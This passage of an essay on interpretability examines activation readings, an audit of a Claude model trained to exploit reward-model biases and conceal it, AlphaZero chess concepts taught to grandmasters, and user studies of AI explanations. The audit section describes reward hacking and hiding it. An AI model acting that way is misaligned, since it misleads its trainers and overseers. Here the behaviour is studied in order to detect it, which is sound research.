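| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder, most of the direction | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

Ablation gave similar results. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every word, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely changed it on multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements. The directions that seemed to hold a carried digit in Llama 3.1 8B had failed this kind of test.

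A word can appear in a reading of a model's activations without playing any part in the task at hand. When Claude was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the reading. Swapping it for "French" made Claude misidentify the passage's language and name Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Only the swap showed which of these tasks depended on the word.

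Anyone with the weights and the same texts can recompute a J-lens reading, and it involves no verbaliser that could add made-up details. But the reading is a poorer description than a verbaliser's. The lens handles only single vocabulary items, so "prompt injection" comes out as two separate words, and the list "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some readings make no sense to anyone. Anyone who wants a sentence has to write it themselves, and two people may write different sentences from the same reading.

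### Models with a planted goal

Researchers can test a description's predictions without knowing how the description was produced. Lek and colleagues gave a language model only the descriptions and asked it to predict whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. It did fairly well, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a reader of the original text would probably do well on most such tests too. A better test requires something that is true of the target model but absent from the text, which researchers can provide by planting it in the model.

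Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Earlier researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then questioned the model. The audit succeeded if the auditor discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors.

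Anthropic reports that auditors with the autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The descriptions helped auditors connect the odd behaviours, but not find significantly more of them.

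This is a real achievement for a method that nobody had trained on the secret's documents. The test is weaker evidence that the words came from the activation, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the planted goal and so had the invented study in its own weights. The activation might have supplied no more than "chocolate", and the verbaliser's weights the rest. This may not matter to an auditor, since what the copy learned is also evidence of what the model learned, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what that activation encoded. A useful control would be to give the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku and check whether its descriptions still mention reward-model biases. The Taboo test is cleaner in this respect, because the oracle had never learned the secret words.

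*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models with planted quirks and found that interpretability results also depended strongly on the training method used to plant them. A success rate of 12% to 15% on one model is therefore a poor predictor of how often the same approach would uncover a goal that arose by accident.

Anthropic reports one good case of a problem that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, searched for it, and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language. These mismatched pairs are in the data whether or not the model ever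 believed its user was Russian.

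## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

People might be able to learn a network's concept from examples even if nobody can describe it well in English. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four of the world's best chess players in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Any concepts it has that people lack belong to the set that Ayonrinde and Jaburi write as $C_M \setminus C_H$, and the researchers tested whether some of these are unfamiliar to people but still learnable.

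### From a preferred line of play to a concept

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores how the game might continue. The search prefers one line of play and rejects many others. Schut and colleagues assumed that there is usually a reason for the preference, and that the reason appears as a direction in the network's activations. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations in one layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a rejected line. They looked for a direction $v$ with

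$$v\cdot z_t^+ \ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^- \quad\text{for every } t.$$

Among the directions that meet these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, $\sum_i|v_i|$, which favours directions with few non-zero entries. As written, this method would choose a direction of all zeros, so some further rule must exclude it. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

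They then searched for other positions in which the same $v$ separates the preferred line from a rejected one. These positions, called prototypes, are the examples from which someone could learn the concept.

To filter out directions that were useless for teaching, Schut and colleagues first tested them on another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other copies of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. If a concept was useful, the student trained on its prototypes should improve faster on the test positions than the other copies. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

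The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each $v$ from a limited number of basic directions, taken either from the network's activations on grandmasters' games or from its activations on AlphaZero's own games. They kept $v$ only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error at every number of directions they allowed. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

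Neither filter depends on whether a chess player finds the concept impressive. But the novelty score compares two collections of games, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could score as new. Outsiders can't recompute the scores, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. They can examine the positions used in the human experiment, which Schut and colleagues published, and they could try the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

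### A bishop that takes a detour

In one position, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. Black can then attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster had put it.

The detour's only apparent effect is to let Black move a pawn to h6, but that pawn move makes a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is nine points of material for six. White still stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

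In a second position for the same concept, which looks quite different, White makes a quiet queen move and, in one continuation, later gives up a pawn in front of its own king to open the position. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit that this description may be incomplete and that the similarity between the two positions may not be immediately clear. They also related $v$ to concepts that people had already labelled, and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces. These descriptions are so general that a strong player could probably apply them to hundreds of unrelated plans.

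### Before and after

All four grandmasters were current or former holders of a world title. Each first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, covering three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The puzzles were randomly split between the first and last stages. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

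| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.)

All four players improved, but the fourth player's gain was a single puzzle. Each player studied different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight of them, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because even the least scattered results that fit the published counts would give about 0.3. The average would then still be more than two standard errors above zero, but this calculation treats the results for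 the 13 concepts as independent, and they came from only four people. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the sample size. Schut and colleagues compared the student program with copies trained on random positions, but they describe no grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games before taking the same test. The players may therefore have learned something general, such as that the obvious move is usually wrong in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and reply that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas. The reply is only partly convincing, because the puzzles came from positions in which a stronger and a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed. This made them unusually deceptive, and a player who noticed would have good reason to distrust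 a natural move like the bishop to e3.

A control would have been fairly easy to add because the players studied different concepts. The first grandmaster could also have taken the second's puzzles before and after the lesson. If the first player's scores had risen as much on the second's concepts as on those taught, the lesson would have taught a general attitude rather than particular concepts.

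### What a correct move shows

A player can find AlphaZero's move without understanding the idea behind it. Bishop to g5 is a common move, so someone might play it for ordinary reasons and never see the queen sacrifice.

Conversely, a low score may reflect poor calculation or a difference in judgement rather than a missing concept. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, raises the possibility that grandmasters know an idea but miss the move because they calculate less accurately than the program. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes players who mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but did not choose it.

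A sorting test would distinguish better between these possibilities. Researchers could show a player 20 new positions, half of them prototypes of the concept and half prototypes of other concepts, and ask which ones belong together. Calculating deeply would help less with this task, and a general suspicion of obvious moves would hardly help.

The players never saw a name or description for any concept, and nobody scored them on whether they could supply one. They did explain individual plans well. One said that the queen move in the second position stops a black knight and protects a pawn, and called the later pawn advance "not natural". This comment explains one plan in one position, but not what that plan has in common with a bishop's detour in another game.

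If intelligibility is a skill, as de Regt largely treats it, the missing description doesn't matter much. A player who reliably finds the right plan in new positions understands something even if they can't describe it, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. On this view, the experiment gives modest evidence that at least some machine concepts are intelligible to people who have spent their lives on chess.

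But a skill is difficult to share and to criticise. Another grandmaster would have to learn it from the positions. A critic can test whether the skill works but can't point out a mistake in an idea nobody has stated. Researchers could test the written description separately by giving it to new players without the puzzles. If their scores didn't improve, the description would have failed to convey the concept, even if the players thought they understood it.

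The players' success is also only weak evidence that $v$ is a concept AlphaZero uses, because they learned from positions selected using $v$. A different direction that selected the same positions would have produced the same lesson and scores.

### Predicting correctly for the wrong reason

A larger experiment directly examined the gap between having a skill and being able to state it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict the decisions of a simulated AI. Each person saw randomly wandering curves, each with a section highlighted as important to the decision. The experimenters had added either a peak, which made the curve class A, or a valley, which made it class B. Similar peaks and valleys occurred by chance all along the curve, so people needed the highlighting, which showed them where to look but not what to look for.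 They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without it.

Because the experimenters had written the rule themselves, they could control how accurate the explanations were. They did this by shifting the highlighting partly off the section that mattered.

| Overlap with the section that mattered | Correct predictions | People who stated the rule | People who felt they understood the AI |
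|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | not reported |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so at 70% overlap people predicted hardly better than chance, yet two in five agreed that they understood how the AI worked. People's ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, and even then mainly among those who predicted well. People who had failed to understand could not tell this from their feeling of understanding, which is consistent with Trout's view.

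Fully correct explanations didn't guarantee understanding either. With perfect highlighting, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and many of the others stayed near chance. Of the 23 good predictors, 12 could state the rule, nine stated a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. The nine might have learned to associate certain shapes with certain classes without being able to say how, or struggled to describe a curve in a sentence. Two coders judged the answers independently and disagreed about 27 of the 200 before agreeing on a verdict, so the categories are a little rough.

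Of the 14 people who stated the rule correctly under perfect highlighting, 12 were good predictors, but at 85% overlap only eight of 17 were. Stating the rule correctly therefore seems to be good evidence of predictive skill when the explanation is accurate, but the skill is much weaker evidence that a person can state the rule. If the grandmasters resembled these volunteers, some of them improved while mistaken about what they had learned.

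### More confidence, little more accuracy

All of Baer and colleagues' volunteers had some explanation, so their results can't show how much better people do with an explanation than without one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made that comparison. 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a variation on it. The first question might be whether all birds fly, and the second whether some birds do. They then read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again.

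Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct answers out of 700. Hong and Roth count this as a measurable improvement, but people might have gained as much from looking at the question again.

The average effect was small, but some explanations did help. Accuracy rose by six points when a follow-up question supplied extra facts, and people did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

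Language models acting as judges benefited far more. Across the full set of questions, explanations improved a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger judge's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time. Researchers use such judges because human studies are hard to scale, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a model can bypass the explanation it is supposed to use. So the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested with a model judge might help people much less, or not at all.

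Confidence also rose without accuracy when people used an AI's advice to answer difficult questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed their confidence. Adding an explanation then raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without further improving accuracy. The study tested people's decisions, not whether they understood the AI.

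People's confidence sometimes tracks their accuracy. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) had people predict which bird species an image classifier would choose, and their average confidence on a four-point scale was 2.95 when they were correct and 2.32 when they were incorrect. But researchers have to measure accuracy to find out whether confidence tracks it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that written explanations raised people's perceived understanding of an AI's decisions from 3.61 to 3.96, and also raised their trust. Researchers can't tell from those ratings alone whether the explanations worked or were merely pleasant to read.

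### Few tests of mechanistic findings

GPT-4 wrote its explanations about itself, and the highlighted curves came from a simulation. Researchers have run few comparable experiments on mechanistic findings. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes one that comes close. Eidt and Feldhus built a website that presents analyses of a seven-billion-parameter language model, including circuit graphs like those Anthropic made for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A second model writes a plain-English account of each graph.

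Eighteen computer science students used the site for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each kind of analysis. Novices averaged 95%, people with intermediate experience 98%, and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the site reduced the advantage of prior experience, but the questions may just have been too easy to show who understood more. The study had no comparison group that saw the graphs without the written accounts, and it didn't ask anyone to predict what the model would do with a new prompt. The students showed that they could answer questions about the analyses, which is necessary for understanding the model but not enough.

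The prediction test that *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends would fill this gap, and the survey suggests other tests to accompany it. People could use an explanation to find the cause of a model's error, or to propose a repair that researchers then try. For GPT-2's name circuit, one group could read the true account of how the heads suppress a repeated name, a second could read an equally fluent false account, and a third could see only examples of the model's answers. All three would then predict the model's answers to new sentences. Including the false account would show how much of any benefit comes from knowing the mechanism and how much from having an explanation, even a false one.

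The survey gives expense as one reason such studies are rare. Teaching world champions is expensive, but Baer and colleagues paid their 200 volunteers £3 each, or £600 in total. Choosing volunteers may be harder than paying them, because a result from one group may not hold for the people who will have to rely on the explanation.
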